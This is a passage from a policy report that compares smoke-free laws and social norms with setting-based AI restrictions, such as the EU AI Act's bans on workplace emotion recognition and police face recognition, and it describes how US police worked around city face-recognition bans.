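The last figure comes from only three estimates and could plausibly be anywhere from 18 to 69 percent. Non-smokers supported the rules much more than smokers did, but parents supported them no more than other people did, even for places meant for children. The gap in support between rules for cars carrying children and rules for cars in general suggests that people care more about harm to a bystander who can't leave than about smoking itself.

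Most of the studies asked about rules that nobody had yet proposed, and it is easy to support a ban that may never take effect. Boderie and colleagues conclude that support generally rises once a policy begins, but the evidence they found is less clear. Of the 12 studies that measured support more than once around a policy's start, six found a significant increase and six found no significant change, although support was already high in some of the latter. One of the six increases was between six months and three years after the rule began, with no measurement from before it.

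Only one of the 12 studies had a comparison group. In that study, students at a university that banned smoking on campus became more favourable to the ban, by 0.8 points on a five-point scale, while opinion at a university without a ban hardly changed. By contrast, support for a smoke-free rule among smokers in apartment blocks was 26 percent beforehand, 23 percent after a year and 29 percent after three. This may be because tenants have to go outside for every cigarette, whereas students can step off campus between lectures.

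### Whether laws change norms or follow them

In the United States, public opinion changed before the law did. By 1988 most people favoured a total ban on smoking in public places, but almost no state had one. Strong disapproval of smoking in states with strict laws could therefore be the cause of those laws rather than their effect. Comparisons between countries have the same problem. *Concern about passive smoking and tobacco control policies in European countries* found that smokers worried more about harming others where tobacco policy was stricter, but the pattern depended heavily on two countries, the United Kingdom and Ireland.

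Surveying the same people before and after a new law is a better test, especially if similar people without such a law are surveyed too. Scotland's ban of March 2006 allowed this comparison because the rest of the United Kingdom introduced its bans more than a year later. The Scottish government had openly hoped to change norms as well as reduce smoke in the air. According to *Expectations and changing attitudes of bar workers*, it wanted Scots to reject smoking as "an outdated and unfashionable practice".

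Brown, Moodie and Hastings, in *A longitudinal study of policy effect (smoke-free legislation) on smoking norms*, interviewed 507 smokers in Scotland and 507 elsewhere in the United Kingdom a month before Scotland's smoking ban, and tried to interview them again a year after it. Support for banning smoking in pubs, on a scale from 1 to 4, rose from 2.44 to 2.75 in Scotland and from 2.34 to 2.54 elsewhere. The difference between the two groups was significant only after the ban. Living with the ban seems to have made Scottish smokers more supportive of it, though their support rose only about a tenth of a point more than support elsewhere.

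On a scale from 1 to 5, the smokers' sense that smoking was socially unacceptable rose from 2.21 to 3.27 in Scotland and from 2.28 to 3.21 in the rest of the UK. The two groups did not differ significantly in either year. Brown and colleagues nevertheless conclude that a ban can make smoking less acceptable. They suggest that news about the Scottish ban, and about the bans soon to follow, also influenced smokers in the rest of the UK. If so, the comparison cannot isolate the law's effect. The study also lost almost half its participants before the second interview.

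Public Health Scotland's *Impact of Scotland's smoke-free public spaces legislation 20 years on* (2026) credits the law with changing social attitudes and norms. Attitudes in Scotland did change, but at least in the first year, smokers' sense of disapproval grew about as much in places without a ban.

There is stronger evidence that people come to like a ban after it starts. Fong's *Reductions in tobacco smoke pollution and increases in support* compared smokers in Ireland and the United Kingdom before and after the Irish law of 2004, and found that support for smoke-free public places grew. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of France's Indoor Smoke-Free Law* found that the share of French smokers who wanted completely smoke-free workplaces rose from 41.5 percent before the national law to 54.3 percent after it, and to 68.5 percent a few years later. Support among non-smokers rose from 52.9 to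 73.4 percent. The French study had no comparison group, but a 27-point rise among smokers in about five years would be fast for a trend unrelated to the law.

A law may also strengthen norms mainly among people who already hold them. Brown and colleagues describe a study by Albers and others of smokers in 351 Massachusetts towns, some of which had strict rules on smoking in restaurants. The rules seemed to reinforce disapproval among smokers who already considered smoking unacceptable. Smokers who had previously tried to quit had about three times the odds of trying again if they lived in a town with strict rules, but the rules had no measurable effect on whether smokers succeeded in quitting.

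Overall, norms helped produce the first smoke-free laws, and the laws then made more people accept smoke-free places. It is much less certain that the laws made smokers feel more disapproval of smoking itself.

### Homes that became smoke-free without a law

Smoke-free laws rarely apply to private homes, so a household that sends smokers outside is following its own rule. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention reported in 2014 that the share of American households with such a rule rose from 43 percent in 1992–93 to 83 percent in 2010–11. Part of the rise reflects a decline in households with a smoker, but among those that still had one, the share rose from about 10 to 46 percent, which means millions of smokers accepted a restriction at home that inspectors could not have enforced.

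This shows that norms can change behaviour without a legal penalty. It doesn't show that they would have changed as much without any laws, because smoke-free workplaces and restaurants were spreading over the same years. Smokers who get used to stepping outside at work may do the same at home. Parents also learned more about the risks of secondhand smoke, and could have adopted a household rule for that reason, whatever their neighbours thought.

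In the European Union, the share of homes that are smoke-free still ranges from 44 percent in Greece to 79 percent in Ireland, according to Feliu, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *European Code Against Cancer, 5th edition*. In every member state, people from disadvantaged backgrounds are more exposed to smoke at home, so a norm that spreads by example may reach them last.

### When the answers follow the norm

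Daily smokers reported less social disapproval of smoking in 2013–15 than in 2002, even though tobacco laws became stricter and smoking became less common in all four countries surveyed. East, Hitchman and colleagues (2019), in *Trends in Social Norms Towards Smoking Between 2002 and 2015*, had expected reported disapproval to rise steadily as tobacco policy denormalized smoking. They analysed 57,086 interviews with 23,831 daily smokers from the survey that Hammond and colleagues had used. The share who agreed that society disapproves of smoking rose from 83 percent in 2002 to 87 percent in 2006–07, then fell to 78 percent by 2013–15. The share who said that people important to them thought they should not smoke fell from 89 to 82 percent.

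East and colleagues offer several explanations but could not confirm any of them. Smokers who always go outside may meet fewer complaints and conclude that people mind less, even if they don't. Social media, which spread from about 2006, may have exposed smokers to more pro-smoking content. E-cigarettes are an unlikely cause, because they became popular only around 2010, after the decline had begun.

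Quitting can also change the share of smokers who feel that society disapproves, without anyone changing their mind. Suppose 85 of 100 smokers feel this disapproval. If 20 of those 85 quit, 65 of the remaining 80, or 81 percent, still feel it. A survey of current smokers would then show less perceived disapproval because disapproval had led some smokers to quit. Some of the decline that East and colleagues found could have arisen this way, although their sample also gained new smokers each year.

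Interviewing the same people repeatedly also distorts the results. The share of smokers who said most of their friends smoked seemed to fall over the years. The trend disappeared once East and colleagues adjusted for how many times each person had taken part, because those who had taken part more times reported fewer friends who smoked.

A norm against smoking also discourages people from admitting that they smoke, which is the hardest problem for these surveys. If fewer parents say they smoke near their children, fewer may be doing it, or more may be ashamed to say so. Either would look like success in a survey, and the error grows as the norm strengthens. Saliva tests can detect false answers about smoking, but no laboratory test can show whether someone privately disapproves of it. Surveys on other disapproved habits, such as passing off a chatbot's work as one's own, have the same weakness.

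People's accounts of their own motives are also unreliable. Brown and colleagues cite figures from Ireland in which 46 percent of smokers said the ban had made them more likely to consider quitting, and 80 percent of those who quit said it had helped them. Someone who has just quit may credit the law because it is being widely discussed. Smokers who carry on have an incentive to play down its influence. In the four-country survey, those who had never tried to quit held most firmly to beliefs that excuse smoking.

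### Disapproval of smoking, of smokers and of the industry

A woman may dislike cigarette smoke, feel sorry for her brother who smokes, and despise the company that sells to him. Surveys that ask about only one of these attitudes don't measure the others, and campaigns can encourage one without the rest.

Hammond and colleagues measured attitudes to the tobacco industry separately from disapproval of smoking. Three-quarters of smokers did not trust tobacco companies to tell the truth, but smokers were almost evenly divided on whether the companies should take responsibility for the harm caused by smoking. Smokers who felt more disapproval were only slightly more likely to distrust the industry. Women reported more social disapproval than men but less hostility to the companies.

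Distrust of the industry was associated with stronger intentions to quit, even after Hammond and colleagues controlled for social disapproval, but it did not predict who had quit eight months later. Smokers whose distrust grew between the two interviews were more likely to have quit, though some may have become more distrustful after quitting. *Adolescent Support for Tobacco Control Policies and Associations with Tobacco Denormalization Beliefs* (Chen, Ho and colleagues, 2019) surveyed 13,964 secondary school students in Hong Kong. Among non-smokers, disapproval of smoking and distrust of the industry were each associated with support for all 14 tobacco policies in the survey.

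Other questions concern the smoker as a person. *Smoking beliefs across genders, a comparative analysis of seven European countries* covers, for example, the beliefs that most people would be reluctant to date a smoker and that most would not hire one to babysit. Parents can protect a child from smoke by not letting the babysitter smoke indoors, but refusing to hire someone who smokes only on her own balcony is a judgment about her.

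Tobacco companies have promoted the norm that smoking is acceptable if the smoker is polite. Teed and colleagues describe the industry's "Courtesy of Choice" programme, which encouraged hotels and restaurants to provide smoking and non-smoking areas voluntarily. In Japan, many towns that restrict smoking in the street still allow it if the smoker carries a portable ashtray. The ashtrays reduce litter but not smoke. Tobacco interest groups used these outdoor rules to argue against indoor ones.

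### The dispute over stigma

In 1963 the sociologist Erving Goffman described stigma as a process in which other people's reactions spoil a person's normal identity. His examples included addiction and alcoholism but not smoking, which was still ordinary.

In 2006, Ronald Bayer and Jennifer Stuber wrote about the stigma attached to smokers in the American Journal of Public Health. Health officials had learned from the AIDS epidemic that stigma was cruel and could undermine prevention, yet the campaign against tobacco had helped to stigmatise smokers. Bayer and Stuber asked whether this was a moralising dead end or a public health achievement with unacknowledged harms.

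Kirsten Bell and colleagues argued in Social Science & Medicine in 2010 that stigma would not reduce smoking among disadvantaged people, who by then made up most smokers. They thought it would widen health inequalities by making it harder for these smokers to get medical care. A 2015 review by Evans-Polce and colleagues examined *self-stigma*, which occurs when smokers come to share other people's contempt for them. It found that some smokers became more determined to quit, while others felt more stress, avoided company or resisted quitting more strongly.

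*Is the perceived public stigma of smokers associated with value opposites?* (2024), a Norwegian study, acknowledges that much of this evidence comes from interviews. Interviews can show how stigma affects people but not how many it affects. A 23-year-old man in New Zealand, quoted in *A qualitative exploration of young adult smokers' responses to novel tobacco warnings*, said he smoked only at his house because doing it in public was "kind of embarrassing". He still smoked, but in a place where anyone he lived with might breathe more of the smoke.

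Disapproval from outsiders can also make the company of other smokers more valuable. *Addressing Smoking Cessation among Women in Substance Use Treatment* describes women who felt stigmatised as single mothers who smoked. Smoking was the main social activity at their treatment centres, and some women who had quit before arriving started again to make friends. Hammond and colleagues similarly suggest that smokers who huddle in doorways during Canadian winters may support one another in resisting the norm against smoking.

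In a survey of New Yorkers published in 2009, Stuber and Sandro Galea found that fewer than one in ten smokers had hidden their smoking from a doctor, and they argued that stigma was one reason. The true share could be higher, since people who hide their smoking from a doctor may also hide it from an interviewer. A doctor who doesn't know that a patient smokes can't offer help with quitting and may misread a persistent cough.

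### Who bears the cost

Smoking has become concentrated among poorer people. In the European Union, tobacco use is on average 5.4 percentage points higher among the most deprived people than among the least deprived, according to Feliu and colleagues. Contempt for smokers therefore falls more often on people who already have low status.

Disapproval may have contributed to this concentration. Hammond and colleagues found that smokers with more education and higher incomes felt more disapproval, perhaps because fewer of the people around them smoked. If pressure from friends and colleagues leads some people to quit, the well-off would quit first, leaving smoking more common among the poor. Stress and unequal access to help with quitting could produce the same pattern without any stigma.

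Defenders of denormalization reply that a smoker who quits out of embarrassment may gain years of life. Feliu and colleagues report that smoking kills about 700,000 people a year in the European Union. If disapproval prevented even 1 percent of those deaths, it would save 7,000 lives a year, including those of many poor people. The Norwegian study raises concerns about stigma but also states that denormalization has reduced smoking.

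UCSD's *Smoking Cessation Rates Are Up, Cigarette Consumption Is Down* reports Karen Messer's finding that California smokers aged 20 to 34 increased their rate of quitting by 50 percent after the state's anti-smoking campaign began. She thought the likely reason was changing norms, including restrictions on smoking at work and at home. But California also raised its tobacco tax, and the restrictions made smoking less convenient as well as less acceptable, so her result doesn't show how much shame contributed.

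The reply is a strong argument against abandoning smoke-free laws to spare smokers' feelings, but a weaker defence of contempt for smokers, because a rule can keep smoke away from a waiter without anyone thinking less of the customer. Campaigns can also direct disapproval at tobacco companies, and governments can pay for help with quitting. A higher tax could reduce smoking too, by as much as a large shift in norms if Alamar and Glantz are right. It would not require anyone to look down on smokers, but those who could not quit would pay more, and many of them are poor.

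## What AI laws now forbid in particular settings

Several governments have passed laws that keep AI out of particular settings. Their text shows what an employer or a police force may not do, but not whether anyone has stopped doing it. The most detailed example is Article 5 of the EU AI Act, which lists prohibited uses of AI. One prohibition works much like a smoke-free law, because it bans emotion-recognition software in workplaces and schools but leaves it lawful almost everywhere else.

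### The ban on inferring emotions

Article 5(1)(f) of the AI Act prohibits AI systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. Such a system might analyze an employee's face through a webcam and report that she is bored. Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the Act, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), shows that the July 2026 amendments left this ban unchanged.

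The Act's preamble gives two reasons for the ban. One is "serious concerns about the scientific basis" of these systems, since people express emotions differently across cultures and situations. The other is the imbalance of power between employers and workers, or schools and students.

The imbalance of power at work and in education explains why the ban on emotion-recognition software applies only there, and it would justify the ban even if the software worked perfectly. If unreliability were the only problem, the ban should cover shops too, and better software would eventually make it unnecessary. The imbalance also partly answers Dean Ball's objection that a manager may lawfully read an employee's face, because software can watch every face in every meeting and a manager can't.

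### Which data and places count

The European Commission's guidelines limit the ban to inferences from *biometric data*, which describe a person's body or movements, such as their face, voice, gestures, heartbeat or typing rhythm. The ban therefore covers software that infers anger from how someone types an email, but not software that infers it from the email's words.

The Commission applies the ban in Article 5(1)(f) only to systems that use biometric data. The article does not mention biometric data, so the Commission takes this limit from the Act's separate definition of an "emotion recognition system", to make the ban match the Act's other rules on this technology. Only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means, so an employer who scans staff emails for resentment is relying on an interpretation that the court could reject.

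The ban covers inferring emotions but not detecting physical states. An airline may use AI to detect that a pilot is tired. A broadcaster may count how often its newsreaders smile, as long as the software doesn't label them as happy. This distinction offers limited protection, because a manager who receives the count can infer their mood himself.

The guidelines define the workplace broadly enough to include warehouses, shops, cars and video calls, and the ban protects contractors, volunteers and job applicants as well as employees. In education, the ban covers public and private institutions, students of any age, online courses and admission tests. A language app that reads a learner's mood is lawful if the learner chooses to use it, but not if a school requires it. During an online exam, a university may track students' eyes to see whether they are looking at notes, but may not use the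 same software to judge how anxious they are.

The guidelines also allow emotion recognition for training in some cases. Drama students may practise with it if the results cannot affect their grades. A call centre may use it to train an employee if the results don't reach human resources staff or influence her assessment or promotion. The employee would find it hard to check whether her employer had met this condition.

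### The same software for staff and customers

A call centre might buy a program that detects anger in voices and written messages. How the law treats the program depends on whom it analyses and what data it uses.

| What the program analyses | Position under the EU AI Act |
|---|---|
| An employee's voice | Banned, apart from the exceptions for training, medical and safety purposes |
| A customer's voice | Allowed, but the company must tell the customer, and high-risk duties start on 2 December 2027 |
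| The words of a written chat | Outside the ban, whoever wrote them |

The duty to tell customers began on 2 August 2026, according to a report from the Chinese business news outlet Yicai (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). In the report's example, a shop whose cameras analyse customers' expressions to choose which advertisements to show them must put up a clearly visible notice.

Software that monitors customers on telephone calls may also pick up the employee's voice. The guidelines accept some accidental monitoring of staff if staff are not the system's main target. For example, cameras used to detect aggression in a football crowd will also film the security guards. The organisation using the system must take precautions against screening staff and make sure the monitoring does not harm them.

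The guidelines suggest that detecting customers' anger could help employees cope with difficult calls. But a manager could use the same scores to rank employees by how angry their customers sound, or could rank them by the tone of the employees' own written messages. Monitoring would then be displaced from one kind of data to another within the same office, and employees might feel much the same pressure as under the banned system.

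A use that the AI Act allows may still break other laws. In 2022, before the Act existed, Hungary's data protection authority fined Budapest Bank 250 million forints for using AI to analyse the emotions of customers who phoned the bank.

### The medical and safety exception

Under the guidelines, the exception is narrow. Therapeutic use means the use of a certified medical device. An employer may use emotion recognition to help an autistic employee, for example by interpreting colleagues' expressions, but may not use it to look for burnout or depression among staff. Employers also may not use it for general monitoring of stress, even if they describe this as a health measure.

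Safety means protecting life and health, so a shop cannot use theft prevention to justify monitoring its cashiers' emotions. A factory may measure stress or lack of concentration in someone who operates a dangerous machine, if the danger is specific, but it may not use the results to assess that person's work.

An employer must also consider whether a less intrusive method would work. The guidelines suggest obtaining a written expert opinion beforehand, but Article 5 does not require the employer to ask a regulator for permission. The employer is therefore the first to decide whether its own use of AI is allowed, which is a weakness in a rule meant to protect people from their employers.

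### Who is liable and what they can pay

The ban applies to both providers and deployers, so a company may not sell a system for monitoring employees' emotions and an employer may not use one. A person who uses an emotion-reading app on friends at home is not a deployer, because the Act excludes purely personal use.

The maximum fine for breaking any of the Article 5 bans is €35 million or 7 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. For small and medium-sized firms, the lower figure applies. A company with annual sales of €1 billion could therefore pay up to €70 million. An Irish pub that broke the smoking ban of 2004 risked a fine of €3,000.

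National governments may protect workers more than the Act does. The guidelines mention that a country could forbid emotion recognition at work even for medical purposes. In this respect the Act differs from the American state laws that stopped towns from passing stricter smoking rules.

### Live face recognition by police

Article 5(1)(h) bans police from using live face recognition in public places, except for three purposes. They may use it to look for missing people and for victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation. They may use it to prevent a terrorist attack or a specific and imminent threat to someone's life or safety. They may also use it to search for a suspect in one of a list of serious crimes, if the crime carries a maximum sentence of at least four years in the country concerned.

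Each country can adopt all three exceptions, some of them or none, and if it passes no such law the ban there is complete.

Even where national law permits a search, the police must meet several conditions:

- They must assess how the system would affect people's rights and register it in an EU database.
- They need approval for each use from a court or an independent authority, which must limit the time, the area and the people sought.
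- In an emergency they may start first, but must request approval within 24 hours. If the answer is no, they must stop and delete all the data and results.
- They must report each use to two regulators, one responsible for AI and one for data protection.

Police may use the system only to confirm the identity of a person they are specifically looking for. Nobody may make a decision that has adverse legal consequences for someone, such as issuing an arrest warrant, solely because the system found a match.

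The face-recognition ban has broader exceptions than the emotion ban but stricter procedures for using them. The police need outside approval, whereas an employer who relies on the safety exception does not. The emotion ban covers sales as well as use, but the face-recognition ban covers only use. Police can therefore lawfully own software that they may run only in rare cases, and a regulator has to find out when they ran it. Police in some American cities got around local bans, which suggests that this can be difficult.

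Neither ban limits the armed forces. The Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, even if a private company operates them.

### Uses allowed under conditions

The high-risk purposes that the Act allows under conditions fall into eight areas, including employment, education and law enforcement. The Act also treats AI as high-risk when it is a safety component in certain regulated products, such as lifts or medical devices.

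A company that sells software for ranking job applicants will have to identify and reduce the risks, check the quality of its data, keep technical records and design the software so that a person can oversee it. An employer that buys the software will have to follow the instructions and assign someone competent to supervise it. Most providers of listed systems, including hiring software, will check their own compliance before sale. Independent assessors are involved mainly with biometric systems.

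*Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026), a briefing from the European Parliament's research service, explains that national authorities can later demand documents, examine the software and impose fines. This allows useful software to stay on the market, but it requires far more expertise than checking whether a banned system is present.

The conditions for listed purposes were due to start in August 2026, and those for regulated products a year later. In July, the European Union postponed both through an amending regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026). Its preamble cites delays in writing technical standards and setting up national authorities.

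| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The original Article 5 bans, including those on emotion inference and live police face recognition |
| 2 August 2026 | Enforcement rules for the bans, and the duty to tell people about permitted emotion recognition |
| 2 December 2026 | New bans on AI-generated sexual imagery |
| 2 December 2027 | Conditions for listed high-risk purposes, such as hiring |
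| 2 August 2028 | Conditions for high-risk AI in regulated products |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

Companies that sell to private customers also have a reason to release products before the conditions take effect, because the conditions will apply to systems already in service only if their design later changes significantly. A hiring tool launched in November 2027 could therefore avoid duties that would apply to an identical one launched a month later. The emotion ban has no such exemption for older systems.

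The European Commission reviews the lists of banned and high-risk uses every year. It can add high-risk uses under its existing powers, but only new legislation can change the bans in Article 5. This makes the bans harder to loosen but also slower to extend to new products.

### The new ban on sexual imagery

Two bans were added to Article 5 on 2 December 2026. One covers AI systems that produce realistic sexual images, video or audio of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent, and the other covers child sexual abuse material. Both are responses to "nudification" apps, which turn an ordinary photograph into a fake nude.

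These rules forbid an output in every setting, and much of the responsibility falls on the provider. A provider breaks the law if it releases a system intended to produce such material. It also breaks the law if it fails to take reasonable precautions and users can foreseeably and repeatedly make the material without major technical changes. The maximum fine is the same as for the other bans, according to *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026).

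*EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Kitson, 2026) mentions abuse detection as one possible precaution. The regulation's preamble also lists removing material from training data and training the model to refuse requests. A rule about what a company may release can therefore affect how it trains a model, although the preamble states that the ban should not prevent companies from developing the technical capability.

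A deployer breaks the ban only by using a system in order to make such material. The rule excludes accidents, cartoonish images and medical uses. Since the Act does not cover purely personal activity, a teenager who makes a fake nude of a classmate at home is probably outside the ban on use, though ordinary criminal law may still apply. The ban on release can still protect the classmate by making a suitable app harder to find.

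Anyone with a phone and a photograph can make fake nudes, so a rule limited to particular settings would do little to prevent them. The EU therefore imposed duties on the companies that supply the software.

### Enforcement of the existing bans

The original bans took effect eighteen months before the rules for enforcing them. The European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), published in May, dates the start of enforcement to 2 August 2026. The Future of Privacy Forum dates it to August 2025. The dates probably differ because the Act's chapter on penalties began to apply in 2025, a year before the chapter that gives regulators their surveillance powers.

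National governments were also late. They had to name their authorities by August 2025, but Marcelin found that the Commission's list of national contact points had only eight entries for 27 countries in March 2026. In May, the Commission reported that governments were still choosing authorities. When the Commission consulted them about changing the bans, they replied that they had little practical experience or concrete data to judge whether the existing bans worked.

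A lack of fines in this period therefore does not show whether employers complied. They may have stopped using emotion recognition as soon as it became illegal, or continued because nobody was checking.

The amending regulation strengthens EU-level enforcement by letting the AI Office, part of the European Commission, inspect the companies it supervises. A company that resists an inspection could have to pay up to 5 percent of its average daily turnover for each day of delay. National authorities will still oversee most employers, so a ban may go largely unenforced in a country that has not staffed its regulator.

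### American rules for therapy and health insurance

The United States has no equivalent of Article 5. States and cities have instead passed rules for particular activities, such as therapy, and particular institutions, such as schools.

Illinois restricted AI in therapy in August 2025. Only licensed professionals may offer therapy there, and they may not let AI talk to clients therapeutically, make decisions about treatment or detect emotions. AI may draft a treatment plan if the therapist reviews and approves it. It may also help with appointments, billing and notes, though a therapist who records sessions for this purpose needs the client's written consent. The state can fine violators up to $10,000 per violation.

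The EU ban on emotion recognition mainly protects people from their employers and schools, so a doctor in Europe may use the technology while examining a patient. Illinois forbids therapists to use emotion recognition on clients because its law protects the relationship between them.

Illinois's restrictions on AI therapy exempt religious counselling, peer support and self-help material that does not claim to be therapy. People may therefore still be able to discuss a divorce with a general-purpose chatbot. If clients who cannot get an AI therapist turn to such chatbots, the law could move some conversations from specialised products to ones not designed for therapy.

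Nevada passed its own law in 2025, aimed largely at companies that present AI as able to provide mental health care. In California, a law in force since January 2025 requires a doctor or another qualified professional to make the final decision when a health insurer refuses treatment as medically unnecessary. Software may assist with the review, and the rule leaves the insurer free to use AI for other work.

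### Human control of nuclear weapons

Some nuclear-armed states have promised to keep AI from deciding whether to use nuclear weapons. In 2022 the United States, the United Kingdom and France committed to keeping humans in control of all actions critical to informing and carrying out such a decision. In November 2024 President Biden and President Xi Jinping of China affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

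The American and Chinese statement is narrower than the 2022 commitment. Under the statement, a president could make the final decision personally but rely on an AI system that wrongly reports incoming missiles. The 2022 wording also covers information critical to the decision, though it does not define how closely a person must check that information.

In December 2024 the US Congress also made it national policy that AI should not compromise the principle that a human must carry out the president's decisions on nuclear weapons. Congress set no separate penalty for violating this policy. The international pledges are not treaties and do not provide for inspections.

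Nuclear command is in some ways well suited to a setting-based restriction. Very few organisations are involved, they are easy to identify, and each has a strong interest in keeping control of its own weapons. But the first failure could be irreversible, and outsiders can't see whether the rule is working because no government lets a rival examine its nuclear command software.

### Federal attempts to block state AI laws

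In May 2025 the US House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. Supporters said companies could not comply with fifty different sets of rules. The Senate removed the provision on 1 July by 99 votes to 1. Later that year Republican leaders tried to use the annual defence bill to override state AI laws, but the final version did not include the measure.

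President Trump then signed an executive order on 11 December 2025. It directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to identify state AI laws it considered too burdensome. States with such laws could lose some federal broadband money under the order.

An executive order cannot repeal a state law. To block one, the administration has to persuade a court that it conflicts with the Constitution or existing federal law, or persuade Congress to pass a law that overrides it. Until then, therapists in Illinois still have to obey the state's restrictions on AI.

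The order also directed officials to draft a bill for Congress that would pre-empt state AI laws, with exceptions for certain kinds, including laws on child safety and on state governments' own use of AI. Such a bill would probably still let a state ban its police from using face recognition. It might not protect state rules on AI use by private therapists or insurers, which the order did not list as exceptions.

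For restrictions on where AI may be used, which state laws Congress pre-empts matters more than how many. Congress could take over the rules on training large models and leave states free to decide how hospitals and employers use them. A ban on all state AI laws would block state rules on both training and use. If Congress put nothing in their place, the ban would have the same effect as the weak state smoking laws that prevented towns from protecting bar workers.

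## Case reports on police face recognition after cities banned it

In May 2019, San Francisco banned its police from using face recognition, almost six years before the EU's ban on live scanning took effect. The American city bans are among the oldest restrictions on where AI may be used. Most of the evidence on how police responded comes from journalists and public records.

American police mostly use face recognition after a crime. An officer submits a picture of an unknown suspect, often from a security camera, and software compares it with a database of mug shots, driving licence photos or images from social media. The software returns a list of similar faces, and the officer judges whether any of them is the suspect. The rules in San Francisco and Austin covered such searches, but the EU ban does not.

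### Whom the bans bound

San Francisco's ban applied to the police and other city agencies, but not to businesses or to the state and federal agencies that work in the city. According to New America's *With Congress Passing on Police Surveillance Bills*, thirteen other cities in California, Massachusetts and Maine had banned government use by September 2020, when Portland, Oregon, became the first to ban commercial use as well. Stop Crime SF, a local group, agreed in its *Statement on San Francisco's Ban of Facial Recognition Technology* that police should not use the technology yet, but wanted an exemption for large public events.

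Austin's city council passed its ban in June 2020, shortly after the police killing of George Floyd and the same month the New York Times reported the first known false arrest linked to face recognition. The resolution barred city employees from using the technology. It also barred them from using "information obtained" from it, which was meant to stop officers from getting results through someone else. The city manager could approve exceptions in cases of imminent danger.

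About 18 American cities had bans by the end of 2020 and five more passed them in 2021, but none did in 2022 or 2023, according to Biometric Update's *US cities weigh value of facial recognition for police*. Rising crime had weakened support for bans. Insurance Journal's *U.S. Cities Are Backing Off Banning Facial Recognition as Crime Rises* (2022) reported that officials in West Lafayette, Indiana, had failed twice in six months to pass a ban, which the mayor, a former police officer, called "a little short-sighted".

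### Searches by neighbouring forces

In an investigation for the Washington Post, MacMillan (2024) found that Austin police received the results of at least 13 face searches from police in Leander, a suburb about 30 miles away. Between May 2022 and January 2024, Austin officers emailed Leander police at least six times to ask for a search. In at least seven other cases, Leander police sent results without a clear request.

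Leander had a contract with Clearview AI, a company whose database holds billions of images scraped from websites. One Leander officer ran most of the searches, and Austin officers shared his name with each other. A detective wrote to him in December 2022 that the robbery unit had recommended him. Clearview forbids customers from sharing their access with other agencies, but he could paste the results into an email.

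Some of the searches seem to have identified suspects. Prosecutors charged one man with aggravated assault and another with armed robbery. The second man said he was innocent, and both were awaiting trial when the article appeared. The Austin department said neither it nor the city had authorised the searches. The resolution already covered information obtained from face recognition, so the problem was not a gap in its wording.

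San Francisco police made at least five face recognition requests to outside agencies, and none of the requests returned a match. Two officers sent them to police in neighbouring Daly City and to a *fusion centre*, an office where several law enforcement agencies share information. A police spokesman said the requests broke the city's rule, but the city did not penalise the department. He would not say whether the department had disciplined the officers.

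Officers may also get a match without asking for one. In 2020 San Francisco police sent other agencies a bulletin with a photograph of a man suspected of firing a gun. The Northern California Regional Intelligence Center replied with a name found with face-matching software. The police said several officers had already recognised him. The centre's director said it runs a face search on every identification request it receives, and the city's ban does not bind it.

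Chesa Boudin, the city's former district attorney, told MacMillan that officers commonly sent out such bulletins in the hope that someone else would run the search. The department called this an "outlandish conspiracy theory".

### What the counts leave out

The thirteen searches in Austin and five requests in San Francisco are minimum figures because they include only the cases that came to light. MacMillan found the Austin searches through public records requests and confidential sources. The San Francisco requests appeared in an annual report that the police must give the city's board of supervisors. A request made by telephone might have left no record in either city.

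Court cases rarely reveal the searches either. Police treat a match as a lead rather than as evidence, so in most places prosecutors do not have to tell defendants about it, and investigators seldom mention it in their reports.

Nobody has counted the searches that the bans prevented, so the compliance rate can't be calculated. Suppose the 13 known Austin searches were the only ones over those 20 months. If police would have made 300 without the ban, it prevented about 96 percent of them. If they would have made 20, it prevented 35 percent. The reports show that some officers broke the rules, but not whether the bans prevented most searches.

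National data on police face recognition are limited. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) found no public data after 2020 on which places use it. In 2020, 54 of 268 sampled cities did. The paper estimated that 32 percent of jurisdictions used it in 2025, with a plausible range of 25 to 56 percent. It could not determine whether wrongful arrests were becoming more common.

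### Gaps in the wording

Some bans allow police to use the results of face recognition searches run by others. The Markup's *Police Say They Can Use Facial Recognition, Despite Bans*, published in January 2021, examined 17 bans and found six cities where officials said police could still obtain information this way.

Pittsburgh's ordinance says it "shall not affect" databases and technology that another government body operates. When the city council passed the ban, council member Ricky Burgess told his colleagues that the city was already using face recognition through the state of Pennsylvania. He voted for the ban under protest and called it "window dressing". The bans in Boston, Madison, Wisconsin, and Alameda, California, had similar clauses.

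Officials also disagreed about what the rules meant. In Easthampton, Massachusetts, a police spokesman said officers could accept matches from other law enforcement agencies but not from businesses. The police chief in nearby Northampton thought her officers could accept both. A lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a civil rights group, said Northampton's ban had no exceptions and barred police from spending even staff time on face recognition.

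Portland's ban on face recognition by businesses reduced one source of outside matches, because shops that cannot scan their customers have no results to send to the police. Amazon spent $12,000 lobbying the city over the ban, and a bankers' association asked for an exception so that its members could give police evidence about robberies.

### Two years of live alerts in New Orleans

New Orleans banned police face recognition in December 2020, a month after a local news site revealed that officers had been using it despite years of denials, according to The Lens' *New Orleans City Council bans facial recognition, predictive policing*. In July 2022, with killings at their highest level since the mid-2000s, the city council voted 4 to 2 to let police use the technology to investigate 39 listed crimes, as Insurance Journal (2022) reported.

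A second ordinance followed in August 2022. Its sponsors wanted a judge to approve each search, but the council dropped that requirement after judges said they needed to understand the technology better, according to The Lens' *Council passes 'guardrails' ordinance on police use of facial recognition* (2022).

Under the 2022 rules, police could search only for specific suspects in violent crimes and could not use face recognition to track people in public places. Officers had to send a still image to a state fusion centre in Baton Rouge, where two trained examiners had to agree on a match. The police then had to report the search to the council. According to The Washington Post's *Police secretly monitored New Orleans with facial recognition cameras* (2025), police records showed only one arrest resulting from this procedure after October 2022.

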